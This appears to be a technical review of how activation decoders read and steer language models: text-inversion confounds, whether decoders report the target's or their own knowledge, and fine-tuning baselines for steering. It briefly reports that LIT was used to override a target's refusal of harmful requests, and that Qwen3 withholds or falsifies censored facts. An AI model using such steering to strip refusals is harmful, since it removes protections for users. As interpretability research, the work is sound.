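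Binder and colleagues' self-predicting models didn't receive extracted activations, so these numbers don't measure how well any decoder works, but the same design is easy to apply to decoders. Suppose a decoder predicts which of two options the target will choose, and is right 82% of the time. A text-only baseline that works out the correct option might score only 60%, because the target often makes mistakes. The decoder would then lead by 22 points. But if the target picks the first option 80% of the time, a behavioural predictor could learn this from past answers and score 80%, leaving the decoder only 2 points ahead.

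The predictor should get as many examples of the target's behaviour as the decoder got, and the same tuning effort. It should also have different weights from the target, because a copy can predict a reply by repeating much of the target's computation, and the comparison is supposed to exclude that internal access. But a different model may do badly because it is less capable or has different general knowledge. Testing several models, including at least one stronger than the target, would make these explanations for a poor result less likely.

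### Text recovery as a training task and as a method

There is a good case for text inversion as a training task, even though it spoils a test. Reproducing a passage is trivial for a model that can see it. But a model that gets only a few activations from the middle of the passage has to learn to extract their content, so ordinary text can serve as training data. A decoder that learns to read activations this way may then be able to answer questions that the text doesn't settle.

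It is uncertain how much this helps. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that loss on context prediction keeps falling as training continues, possibly because the decoder is fitting superficial patterns that don't help with anything else. A decoder may be able to predict the next words of a web page from little more than the preceding words, with very little information about how the target processed them.

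Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, read activations only by recovering text. Their inverter reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at the text's last token, without seeing any question. A separate frozen model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions using only the reconstruction. They argue that errors are hard to trace when a decoder goes straight from activations to an answer, because either the reading or the answering could have failed. With a written reconstruction, a researcher can check what the inverter recovered.

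They trained the inverter on about 166,000 texts and compared it with other methods that they reran on the same data. On questions about the gist and details of the texts, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, Patchscopes scored 3%, SelfIE 12%, an Activation Oracle 42% and a LatentQA decoder 48%. The inverter scored 46% after ordinary training. Four rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, raised this to 61%.

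The questions were about the input text, so recovering that text was the goal rather than a shortcut. The 46% result shows that a method with access only to recovered text can come close to trained decoders on such questions, even from a single activation. The 61% is harder to compare because the other decoders received no DPO, and Qwen3-32B both supplied the DPO rewards and judged the final answers. Fine-tuning on the preferred reconstructions alone helped only marginally, so most of the gain came from the preference training itself. DPO also increased the average length of the reconstructions from 27 to 49 words and made them more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%.

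### How AObench tries to exclude text inversion

AObench is a set of tests released with *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Its designers wanted tasks that an ideal oracle could do but that would be hard to do by reconstructing the nearby text. The table lists seven of these tasks, with an assessment of how much someone could answer by reading the target's complete text.

| Test | What the oracle has to do | Could a reader of the complete text do it? |
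|---|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers for the same tokens after different earlier text | Yes, from the earlier text |
| Persona | Answer questions about the system prompt | Yes, from the system prompt |
| Secret word | Name a word that the target hints at but avoids saying | Only if the text includes enough hints |
| Exam answer | Predict the option the target would choose if interrupted while reasoning | Often, by following the reasoning |
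| Backtracking | Predict whether the target is about to revise its reasoning | Partly, from signs of doubt in the text |
| Hidden number | Name the numbers in an arithmetic problem | Yes, by reading or solving it |
| Problem domain | Identify what the text is about | Yes |

The activation sensitivity test is the most direct attempt to rule out text inversion. The oracle gets activations from identical tokens, so an oracle that only reconstructed those tokens would always give the same answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls it a relatively clean test of whether the oracle uses information specific to the activations. But as with the system prompt, the activations differ because of earlier text, so an oracle could pass by recovering traces of that text.

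The tests for numbers and problem domains mainly measure whether the oracle invents things, and text inversion would help with both. The paper's improvements to training raised the overall AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. That score combines tests that depend on the target's weights with tests that depend only on its input, so it doesn't measure access to privileged information. The tests for the secret word, exam answers and backtracking are more relevant to such access.

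The researchers applied the same idea to the oracle's training data. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on it. The conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls these two requirements targetedness and solvability. Sonnet only predicts that a question is hard to answer from text, and a researcher can check this by giving a text-only model the first part and scoring its answers.

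One task compared an oracle directly with Qwen3-8B given the full text. Both had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, and each answer could earn up to 5 points for correctness. The original Activation Oracle averaged 1.26 with only the final token's activation. It was about level with the text baseline when it had 20 tokens' activations, and it beat the baseline with the last 50, averaging 2.10. A researcher who tested only the final activation would have concluded that reading the text was better.

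The oracle's win at 50 tokens is some evidence that it is useful in practice, but the oracle was trained to answer questions about a model's processing and Qwen3-8B was not. Training Qwen3-8B on the same questions, with the text in place of the activations, would show whether the advantage came from the activations or from the training.

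## Whose knowledge the decoder reports

A decoder's answer about Italy's currency can come from the target's activations or from the decoder's own memory. Both sources give the same answer if the two models have learned the same facts. A decoder that relies on its own memory will be wrong about the target wherever the two models differ. Testing for this requires facts that the target has learned and the decoder hasn't.

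### Invented people

Li and colleagues created such facts with PersonaQA, a dataset about people who don't exist. The main version covers 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, and the researchers fine-tuned a target model on these texts. They then gave the target "My name is" followed by a name, collected the activations, and had the decoder complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". Because the input contains no information except the name, a correct answer must come from the target's weights, the decoder's weights or a lucky guess.

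The dataset has three versions:

- In plain PersonaQA, the attributes suit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- PersonaQA-Shuffled redistributes the attributes among the same people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing.
- PersonaQA-Fantasy invents the names and attributes too. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

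The LIT decoder was trained on the LatentQA data but not on any of these people. The table shows its percentage accuracy with Llama as the target. The last column shows how well Llama itself recalled the Fantasy facts when prompted with phrases such as "x is from".

| Attribute | Text only, plain | LIT, plain | LIT, Shuffled | LIT, Fantasy | Target's own recall, Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
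| Country | 36 | 72 | 3 | 0 | 86 |
| Food | 13 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 67 |
| Drink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Music genre | 9 | 33 | 6 | 0 | 92 |
| Sport | 22 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 68 |
| Board game | 11 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 50 |

On plain PersonaQA, LIT names the right country twice as often as a model that sees only the text. With Ministral the gap is far larger, at 100% against 3%, but it is not good evidence that the decoder gains an advantage from reading activations. Li and colleagues found that the text-only model did badly mostly because it refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit with conversational text. On the Shuffled version, Ministral's LIT decoder scores 1% on countries.

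Teaching the target the original facts evidently didn't help LIT's decoder to give them, which suggests that its wrong answers on the Shuffled version came from the decoder itself. The decoder gave the original country 94% of the time when the target had learned the shuffled facts, and 72% when the target had learned the original ones. Averaged over all six attributes, its answers matched the original facts 40% and 33% of the time, respectively.

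The zeros on Fantasy are harder to interpret. The target recalled most of the facts, so gaps in its knowledge can't explain the zeros. But a decoder scores only if it writes "zephyrball", a word that probably never appeared in its training data, and it could fail to do so even if it had extracted something about the sport from the activations. Answers in the Shuffled version are ordinary words, so LIT's low scores there are better evidence that it ignores what the target has learned. Its training did little to discourage this. The decoder started as a copy of the target, so when it answered a factual question from memory, its memory matched the target's.

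### A knowledgeable target and an ignorant one

Li and colleagues next removed the vocabulary problem by teaching the decoder's underlying model about the Fantasy world before its LIT training. This is the experiment with 200 people in which LIT roughly tied with a linear probe. The target model learned about all 200, but the decoder's model learned about only the 160 who weren't in the test.

They also ran the taught decoder on an ordinary Llama that had learned none of these facts. If the decoder reported only information in the target model, its score on the ordinary Llama should fall to zero, or at least to the level of guessing.

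| Attribute | LIT, target knows | LIT, target doesn't know | Patchscopes, target knows | Patchscopes, target doesn't know | Linear probe, target knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| Food | 25 | 45 | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| Drink | 33 | 28 | 33 | 34 | 30 |
| Music genre | 23 | 23 | 47 | 42 | 20 |
| Sport | 15 | 26 | 34 | 35 | 25 |
| Board game | 28 | 28 | 43 | 50 | 20 |
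| Average | 24 | 27 | 35 | 37 | 25 |

LIT averages 24% when the target has learned the facts and 27% when it hasn't. Using a target that has learned them improves LIT's results on countries and drinks but worsens them on foods and sports. The 8-point gain on countries is unlikely to come from what the target learned, because it recalled countries with only 20% accuracy, compared with 78% or more for every other attribute.

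This result has two weaknesses. With only 240 facts (40 people with six attributes each), chance alone would typically move the difference between two scores by about 4 points, so a small contribution from the target could go unnoticed. The two tests may also have used different people. The paper specifies held-out people for the knowledgeable target, but describes the names given to the ignorant target as ones that the decoder knows. If the decoder had studied those people, memory would account for part of the 27% but none of the 24%, so the 24% could include some facts actually read from the target. Testing both targets on the same 40 held-out people would settle this. The 27% is still a clear warning, because the decoder attributed facts to a target that had never learned them.

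The linear probe's 25% is a rough comparison. A probe has no prior knowledge of the Fantasy world, so Li and colleagues consider it more likely that its correct answers came from the activations. But a probe can learn which answers are common, and even a blind guess among ten equally common answers would score 10%. They don't report a probe on the ignorant target, which would show how much of the 25% is guessing. The probe may also understate what the activations contain, since it received one vector per person and its fitting ran for only five iterations. LIT's tie with the probe could mean that both methods read a weak signal or that both mostly guess.

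Patchscopes has the highest scores in the table, but the any-layer rule gives it 32 attempts at an answer from a short list. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this on PersonaQA-Shuffled by prompting an ordinary Llama 32 times with no activations and accepting any correct output. It scored 19% on sports and 19% on board games, against 24% and 27% for Patchscopes. Most of Patchscopes' success on those two attributes therefore needs no activations. Its 37% average on the ignorant target supports the same conclusion.

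### The reply from Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues addressed the challenge with their more broadly trained decoder. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, with 100 people and 50,000 training texts, under guidance from the original's creators. They chose the shuffled version because its answers can't be guessed from the names but are still words that a model learns in pretraining.

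The oracles were trained on the original model, before it was fine-tuned on the invented people. The facts about these people were therefore in neither the oracle's weights nor the input text, so any success beyond guessing would have to come from the target model.

On this test, broader training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% for the open models, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. LIT averaged under 4% on Li and colleagues' shuffled data, but the two studies used different people, targets and fine-tuning methods, so the difference can't be attributed to the oracles' broader training. Haiku's higher score can't be attributed to broader training either, because all its training mixtures performed about equally well. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have absorbed the facts differently, or that its oracle may have benefited from a different training procedure, which updated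 all the weights instead of using LoRA and took activations from a single middle layer.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that even a perfect decoder could score near 100%. The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions (such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?") correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. Facts that a model can use in only one format may not be robustly present in its activations. A target that has read only a person's name also might not retrieve their favourite board game until asked about it.

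A linear probe could help estimate the ceiling, but too few people in this dataset share any given answer to train one. Karvonen and colleagues point to the 25% that Li and colleagues' probe achieved, but that is a poor estimate of the ceiling here because the probe was lightly trained and its dataset had at most ten answers per attribute.

On yes-or-no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the fine-tuned targets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an oracle may have access to information that the target has difficulty using. These figures may need checking, because a forum post, *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, reports a suspected bug in the released code that makes the questions with the answer "no" vary between runs. The post also describes a decoder that uses trained steering vectors (fixed vectors added to a model's activations) instead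 of LoRA. Removing the target's activations reduced this decoder's accuracy to chance. The result is preliminary and concerns a different decoder, but it fits the view that such decoders can depend on the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues take the trained oracles' lead over the untrained copy as a sign that the oracles extract something from the target. A more direct control would run the same oracle with the same names on the original target, which has no knowledge of the invented people. The oracle's guessing tendencies would stay the same, so if accuracy fell from 14% to 5%, the target's new knowledge would account for 9 of the 14 percentage points.

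The two studies are compatible. A LIT decoder mostly reports what a person's name suggests about them, even when the target has learned otherwise. A more broadly trained oracle probably reports some facts that only the target has learned, but on open models it misses about six in seven of them. Neither study justifies treating a correct answer about a familiar subject as evidence of what the target knows.

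### Censored topics

A decoder's own knowledge is a particular problem when the target withholds information that both models have learned. Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, has learned facts about politically sensitive events but refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested whether Activation Oracles could recover those facts, using three prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

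The oracles distinguished sensitive topics from ordinary ones every time. But an ordinary Qwen model that read the transcript did about as well on most of the prompts, and it gave more detail about what the target had left out on Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. When the researchers ran the oracle without activations, it revealed the censored information more readily than it did with activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work, concludes that the oracle's pretraining knowledge dominated its answers.

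The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it had the same facts and the same tendency to withhold them. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that training it to answer varied questions partly removed this tendency. An untrained copy would therefore be a misleading baseline, because a trained oracle could outperform it simply by withholding less. The three prompts show that an accurate account of a censored event isn't evidence that the oracle read it from the target's activations. They are too few to show that the oracle read nothing from those activations, and it might have detected that the target was withholding something.

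### Making the target and the decoder disagree

Li and colleagues propose collecting inputs for which the target and the decoder's underlying model give different answers. If the target's activations change the decoder's answer, the decoder may be reporting the target's knowledge. Fine-tuning can create such disagreements, and so can choosing models with different training cut-off dates.

With the currency example, the design could work like this:

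1. Fine-tune one copy of the target to believe that Italy uses the yen, and another to believe that it uses the peso. Leave the decoder's model believing that it uses the euro.
2. Reassign the currencies of many other countries too, using the same set of currencies in both copies. Otherwise "yen" might leave a trace throughout one copy's activations, and the decoder could detect that trace without reading anything about Italy.
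3. Confirm that each copy gives its new answers to several differently worded questions.
4. Give both copies the same phrase about Italy, and have one unchanged decoder answer from each copy's activations.

| Answer for the yen copy | Answer for the peso copy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yen | Peso | The decoder reports what each target has learned |
| Euro | Euro | The decoder recognises Italy and answers from its own memory |
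| Yen | Yen | The decoder guesses, and happens to be right about one copy |
| Dollar | Rupee | The activations affect the answer, but the decoder misreads them |

A test with only the yen copy would have counted the third row as a success. Over many countries, the contribution of the target's knowledge is

P(decoder gives answer t | target learned t) − P(decoder gives answer t | target learned something else)

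If the decoder outputs "yen" for 30% of the countries when the target learned "yen" for them, and for 12% of the same countries when the target learned another currency, the target's knowledge contributes 18 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effects of guessing and of the decoder's own memory, because neither depends on which copy of the target the researcher uses.

The decoder's training matters as much as the target's. In another experiment on the shuffled facts, Li and colleagues patched activations from the target's first ten layers into an ordinary Llama, which had not learned the facts. Accuracy was between 1% and 3% whether or not the target had learned them. When both models had learned them, accuracy rose to between 19% and 35%. That rise could come entirely from the decoder. Running a decoder that had learned the facts on a target that hadn't would have tested this.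 A complete experiment needs all four combinations, with the target and the decoder each trained or not trained on the facts.

Targets with the same weights can also differ in their earlier context. Jakkli and colleagues gave a target either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing, then inserted identical words into its reasoning at the point where they took the activations. The oracle classified 59% of the complete puzzles and 57% of the incomplete ones as missing information. Its classification was the same in 53 of 54 pairs, which resembles the fixed guess in the third row. A decoder could pass this test by recovering the earlier text (text inversion), which is a different limitation from that of the currency design.

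Using a decoder from another model family would provide disagreements without any fine-tuning, but such a decoder can fail to read the activations correctly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it averaged 8% on the six relations from the LatentQA comparison, against 64% for a Llama decoder. Given a phrase about paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral correctly referred to a dish but said it came from Japan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate training may be the cause. Such a failure is little evidence of whose knowledge a working decoder would report.

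A wrong answer from a decoder also doesn't prove the fact is absent from the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles that failed to name a secret word were usually confident in their wrong answers, and that disabling some of the oracles' middle-to-late layers restored the word. A disagreement test should therefore record the probability of each candidate currency as well as the written answer.

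Late layers need separate treatment. Li and colleagues taught a target the shuffled facts and a decoder the original ones, then gave the target a list of someone's attributes that ended with "Their name is". When they patched the target's last layers into the same layers of the decoder, it produced part of the right name up to 14% of the time, but never the full name. They attribute this to the target being about to write the first name. The decoder only had to finish the target's computation, and the logit lens, a simpler tool that converts an intermediate vector directly into a next-token prediction, could do the same. A disagreement test should therefore use questions about facts that the target isn't about to state.

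## Fine-tuning and preference tuning as controls for steering

Pan and colleagues use their decoder to steer the target model as well as to read it. Steering means changing a model's behaviour in a chosen way, for example to make it more cheerful or less biased. They argue that if the decoder can steer the target towards a different answer, it must have decoded the concept correctly. The strength of that argument depends on the baselines, because many methods can change a model's behaviour without reading its activations.

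### How a decoder changes the target's weights

Suppose a researcher wants a model to talk like a pirate. The target processes an ordinary instruction, and the decoder receives the resulting activations h with the question "How will the model speak?" The decoder's loss on the wanted answer is

L(h) = −log P("Like a pirate" | h, question)

The gradient ∂L/∂h gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise this loss fastest, so moving them the opposite way makes the wanted answer more probable. Editing the activations every time the model runs would be expensive. Pan and colleagues instead carry the gradient back to the weights φ that produced the activations:

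∂L/∂φ = (∂h/∂φ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂h

The updates change only rank-8 LoRA matrices in layers 0 to 15, roughly 10 million parameters. The decoder was trained to read only layer 15, but steering worked better when the decoder supplied gradients for each layer up to 15 in turn.

The decoder itself generates the desired answers. To reduce bias, the researchers give the target a prompt that begins "Imagine you do not have any stereotypes", and the decoder answers 15 stock questions about the assistant from the activations on that prompt. They then train the target on ordinary instructions, without the prompt, to make the decoder more likely to give the same answers. In effect, training makes the target's activations resemble those of a model that always has the prompt, as measured by the decoder's answers.

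The result is a fine-tuned model that runs without the decoder, so the fair baselines are other methods that update weights. Prompting is still worth including because it shows what someone could achieve without training.

### SFT, DPO and RepE

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. For an output y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, after a prompt x, the loss is

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

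where π is the probability that the model assigns. In the bias experiment, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the target on sentences labelled as unbiased. SFT of this kind makes such sentences more probable, but nothing in its loss compares them with biased ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes that comparison. With w for the preferred output and l for the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

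Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes from that copy. The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. In this experiment, the unbiased sentence was the preferred output.

The loss also keeps falling after the two sentences have become equally likely. Suppose the stereotyped sentence starts with a log-likelihood 4 higher than the unbiased sentence's, and β is 0.1. The loss is 0.69 at the start, 0.51 when the two are equal, and 0.37 when the unbiased sentence leads by 4. A test that rewards equality would give the best score to the model at the point of equality, so someone using DPO for this purpose has to choose when to stop.

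Representation engineering (RepE), a method by Zou and colleagues, looks for one direction in the activations that represents a concept. Pan and colleagues used the prompts "Pretend you are an unbiased person" and "Pretend you are a biased person" to find it. The training-free version of RepE adds that direction, v, to the activations whenever the model runs. The training-based version, LoRRA, trains LoRA matrices to have the same effect. In simplified form, it minimises

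‖h_new − (h_old + αv)‖²

where α is the strength of the change. Pan and colleagues chose LoRRA for the bias experiment so that RepE would also update weights. Of the three rivals, RepE comes closest to isolating the decoder's contribution, since both methods train the target to have different activations. RepE aims for a shift along one fixed direction, while the decoder's gradient can differ from one input to the next.

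### The CrowS-Pairs results

CrowS-Pairs is a dataset of paired sentences that differ by a few words, such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence about mansions. Pan and colleagues measured the average absolute difference in log-likelihood between the sentences in a pair, where zero is ideal. They also measured the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher likelihood, where 50% is ideal. They ran the test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and repeated it on Gemma-3-4b-it.

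| Method | Llama, difference | Llama, % stereotype | Gemma, difference | Gemma, % stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.05 ± 0.09 | 64.3 ± 1.2 | 5.59 ± 0.13 | 57.3 ± 1.2 |
| Prompting | 3.95 ± 0.09 | 67.9 ± 1.1 | 8.44 ± 0.21 | 50.8 ± 1.1 |
| RepE | 4.38 ± 0.10 | 61.5 ± 1.2 | 7.88 ± 0.18 | 56.9 ± 1.2 |
| SFT | 4.61 ± 0.11 | 64.5 ± 1.2 | 5.28 ± 0.12 | 58.3 ± 1.2 |
| DPO | 3.82 ± 0.09 | 61.7 ± 1.2 | 5.57 ± 0.12 | 51.2 ± 1.2 |
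| LIT | 3.70 ± 0.09 | 60.9 ± 1.2 | 5.07 ± 0.13 | 47.6 ± 1.2 |

Pan and colleagues report that LIT is the only method that produced a statistically significant reduction on both measures on Llama. They suspect that RepE did badly because bias is not a linear concept, so moving along one direction pushed some pairs past equality.

The margins are unexplained, but they can be checked against the percentages. If a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in a share p of n pairs, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). All six Llama margins fit this formula with n between roughly 1,650 and 1,730. If they were 95% intervals, the test would need about 6,000 pairs. The original CrowS-Pairs has about 1,500, so the margins are almost certainly standard errors.

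For two independent results a and b, the difference in standard errors is

z = (a − b) / √(SE_a² + SE_b²)

On Llama, LIT lowers the log-likelihood difference by 0.35 relative to the unsteered model. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.09, so z is 2.75, above the usual threshold of about 2. DPO lowers the difference by 0.23, for a z of 1.8, just below the threshold. But LIT's reduction is only 0.12 larger than DPO's, for a z of 0.9, so the gap between the two methods could easily be chance.

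The results aren't independent, however. Every method was tested on the same sentence pairs, and a pair with a large difference before training probably still has a large one afterwards. If ρ is the correlation between two models' scores across pairs, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(SE_a² + SE_b² − 2ρ · SE_a · SE_b)

The published averages don't reveal ρ, but its effect is large:

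| Comparison on Llama | z if ρ = 0 | z if ρ = 0.5 | z if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT against no control | 2.75 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| DPO against no control | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| LIT against DPO | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

DPO's reduction also becomes significant if the models' scores on the same sentence pairs are even moderately correlated, and LIT's lead over DPO does too if the correlation is high. A paired test, which averages the difference between two models' scores on each sentence pair, would show whether each difference is significant, using scores that the researchers must already have had.

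If the results are independent, LIT improves Llama's percentage of stereotyped preferences by 2.0 standard errors, and DPO improves it by 1.5. LIT leads DPO by 0.8 percentage points, or about a dozen sentence pairs. McNemar's test, a paired test for percentages, would count only the pairs on which the two models disagree. Neither the standard errors nor McNemar's test would account for variation between training runs, so each method also needs several runs with different random seeds.

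The results on Gemma strengthen the case for LIT on log-likelihood. LIT again has the smallest difference, and it beats DPO by 2.8 standard errors even in an unpaired comparison. SFT, the worst method on Llama, is now second, 1.2 standard errors behind LIT. On the other measure, LIT has the lowest figure, 47.6%, but this overshoots the ideal of 50% by 2 standard errors, and prompting and DPO are both closer.

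### Which side had more data?

For SFT and DPO, Pan and colleagues used training data from StereoSet, which has 2,000 sequences labelled as biased or unbiased and which they describe as very similar to the test, CrowS-Pairs. LIT had no labelled sentences about stereotypes. If LIT matches DPO without them, that is an advantage for anyone who wants to steer a model towards behaviour for which no dataset exists.

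LIT depends on a decoder trained on 16,732 other examples, which SFT and DPO did not benefit from. The examples about goals and personas train the decoder to recognise how an instruction such as "be unbiased" changes an assistant, which is very relevant to this task.

The decoder can be reused, which partly justifies leaving its training out of the comparison. Training it once on 16,732 examples uses fewer examples in total than training on 2,000 for each behaviour, once there are nine or more behaviours. This assumes that every behaviour needs a dataset like StereoSet. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write their training examples in *AxBench* for less than $0.00006 each, so data for a new behaviour may cost very little.

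A more closely matched control would give SFT and DPO the same starting material as LIT. The target could answer the ordinary instructions once with the "no stereotypes" prompt and once with a prompt to be biased. SFT would train on the first set of answers with the prompt removed, and DPO would use the first set as preferred answers and the second as rejected ones. Both methods would then use LIT's instructions and its description of the wanted behaviour, but not its decoder. Running LIT with an untrained copy of the target as the decoder would test how much LIT gains from the LatentQA training.

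LIT also needs a placebo control, because any fine-tuning on ordinary instructions might change the target's scores on CrowS-Pairs, regardless of which behavior the decoder's gradient is meant to produce. Steering the target to talk like a pirate, with the same instructions and number of updates, would show how large that general effect is.

The prompting baseline was weakly worded. It put "Pretend you are unbiased" immediately before each sentence, while LIT's prompt asked for as few stereotypes as possible in every response. The test also measures the probability of fixed sentences, whereas an instruction-tuned model has mainly learned to follow instructions when writing replies.

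### Steering sentiment and personas

Pan and colleagues also had the target continue 5,000 text openings with the opposite sentiment. A classifier rated the continuations from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

| Method | Steering towards positive (higher is better) | Steering towards negative (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2.80 | 2.69 |
| DExperts | 2.43 | 3.32 |
| RepE | 3.19 | 2.52 |
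| LIT | 2.83 | 2.41 |

RepE clearly beat LIT in the positive direction and lost to it by a smaller margin in the negative direction. DExperts steers a model's output with two fine-tuned versions of the model, one positive and one negative. It did worse than prompting in both directions, but the test comes from the paper that introduced DExperts, so the method may not have been working properly here. Pan and colleagues didn't include plain SFT or DPO.

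In another test, Pan and colleagues steered Llama to love the Golden Gate Bridge, imitating a version of Claude that Anthropic had made obsessed with it. LIT produced fluent replies that kept returning to the bridge, while RepE's replies often degenerated into gibberish. This time they used the training-free version of RepE, which leaves the weights unchanged. A steering vector also produces gibberish when it is too strong. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example in which a model steered towards hair wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair at one strength and repeated the word "hair" at a higher one. A fair comparison would first tune RepE's strength on separate prompts. Pan and colleagues also used LIT to override the target's refusal of harmful requests, but they compared it only with prompting, so that test can't rank LIT against fine-tuning.

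### Prompting and fine-tuning on AxBench

AxBench compares many more steering methods on one task, but it doesn't include LIT. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from labels for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. For each concept, a method could use 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept.

The steered model then responded to ten ordinary instructions. A language model judged each response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

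3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response's score is the harmonic mean of its three ratings, so one rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question is rated 2, 0 and 2, and scores 0. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 values, picked the best for each concept on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five.

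| Method | What it changes | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An added prompt by a language model | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained low-rank edit | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| SFT | All weights | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | Low-rank additions to the weights | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
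| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along the average difference between examples | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Activations, along one feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | Activations, along the probe's direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting clearly outperforms the other methods on the larger model and roughly ties with LoReFT on the smaller one. Because of limited resources, Wu and colleagues ran SFT only on the smaller model, with only 20 concepts per layer. SFT changes every layer, so its two scores differ because of the concepts and chance rather than the choice of layer. The 0.08 gap between them makes SFT's rank among the top methods uncertain, but its lead over SAEs is too large for this variation to reverse.

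A paper that compared a new steering method only with SAEs, or with the average difference between examples, could therefore report a large gain even if the method performed far worse than a prompt. The bias experiment was better designed because its baselines included prompting and two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning.

AxBench also bears on the argument that successful steering proves a method can read a model's activations. Linear probes that barely steered were among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept, with an average AUC of 0.940. Fine-tuning steered well without detecting anything, so success at one task is poor evidence of ability at the other. LIT's steering is somewhat better evidence than LoRA's, because the gradient reaches the target only through the activations that the decoder receives. If steering towards "unbiased" changes bias and the pirate placebo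 doesn't, the decoder must link those activations to something that affects bias, though it may not be able to describe them accurately.

### The replies about sparse autoencoders

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench chose the wrong SAE features. Some features respond to patterns in the input, while others affect what the model writes, and few do both. To find the second kind, they amplify a feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the words associated with the feature become. They then keep only features with a high score. On Gemma-2-9B, this produced the following AxBench scores:

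| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, strictest selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With feature selection, SAEs come close to LoRA at layer 20 and overtake ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Selection accounts for about 70% of the total gain at layer 20 but only 25% at layer 31. The rest of the gain was there before any selection, presumably because Arad and colleagues applied the features differently.

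The rival methods' scores come from the AxBench paper and cover all the concepts, while selection removes the concepts whose features score badly. If half the concepts remained and the removed ones counted as zero, 0.546 would become 0.273, lower than the score without selection. Running LoRA and ReFT-r1 on the remaining concepts would give a fair comparison. Testing a decoder only on the questions it answered with high confidence would create the same problem as selection does here.

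Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabeled SAE features by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. Features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, but not as well as prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so part of the gain may have come from simpler concepts. Simpler concepts don't fully explain the gain, however, because features and prompts scored nearly the same on how well the text included the concept.

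They also object that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. They further object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because the model was trained to follow prompts. That would matter for a claim about how well features represent concepts. But someone who wants to control a model can use that earlier training without doing any more, so a method that loses to a prompt needs some other advantage.

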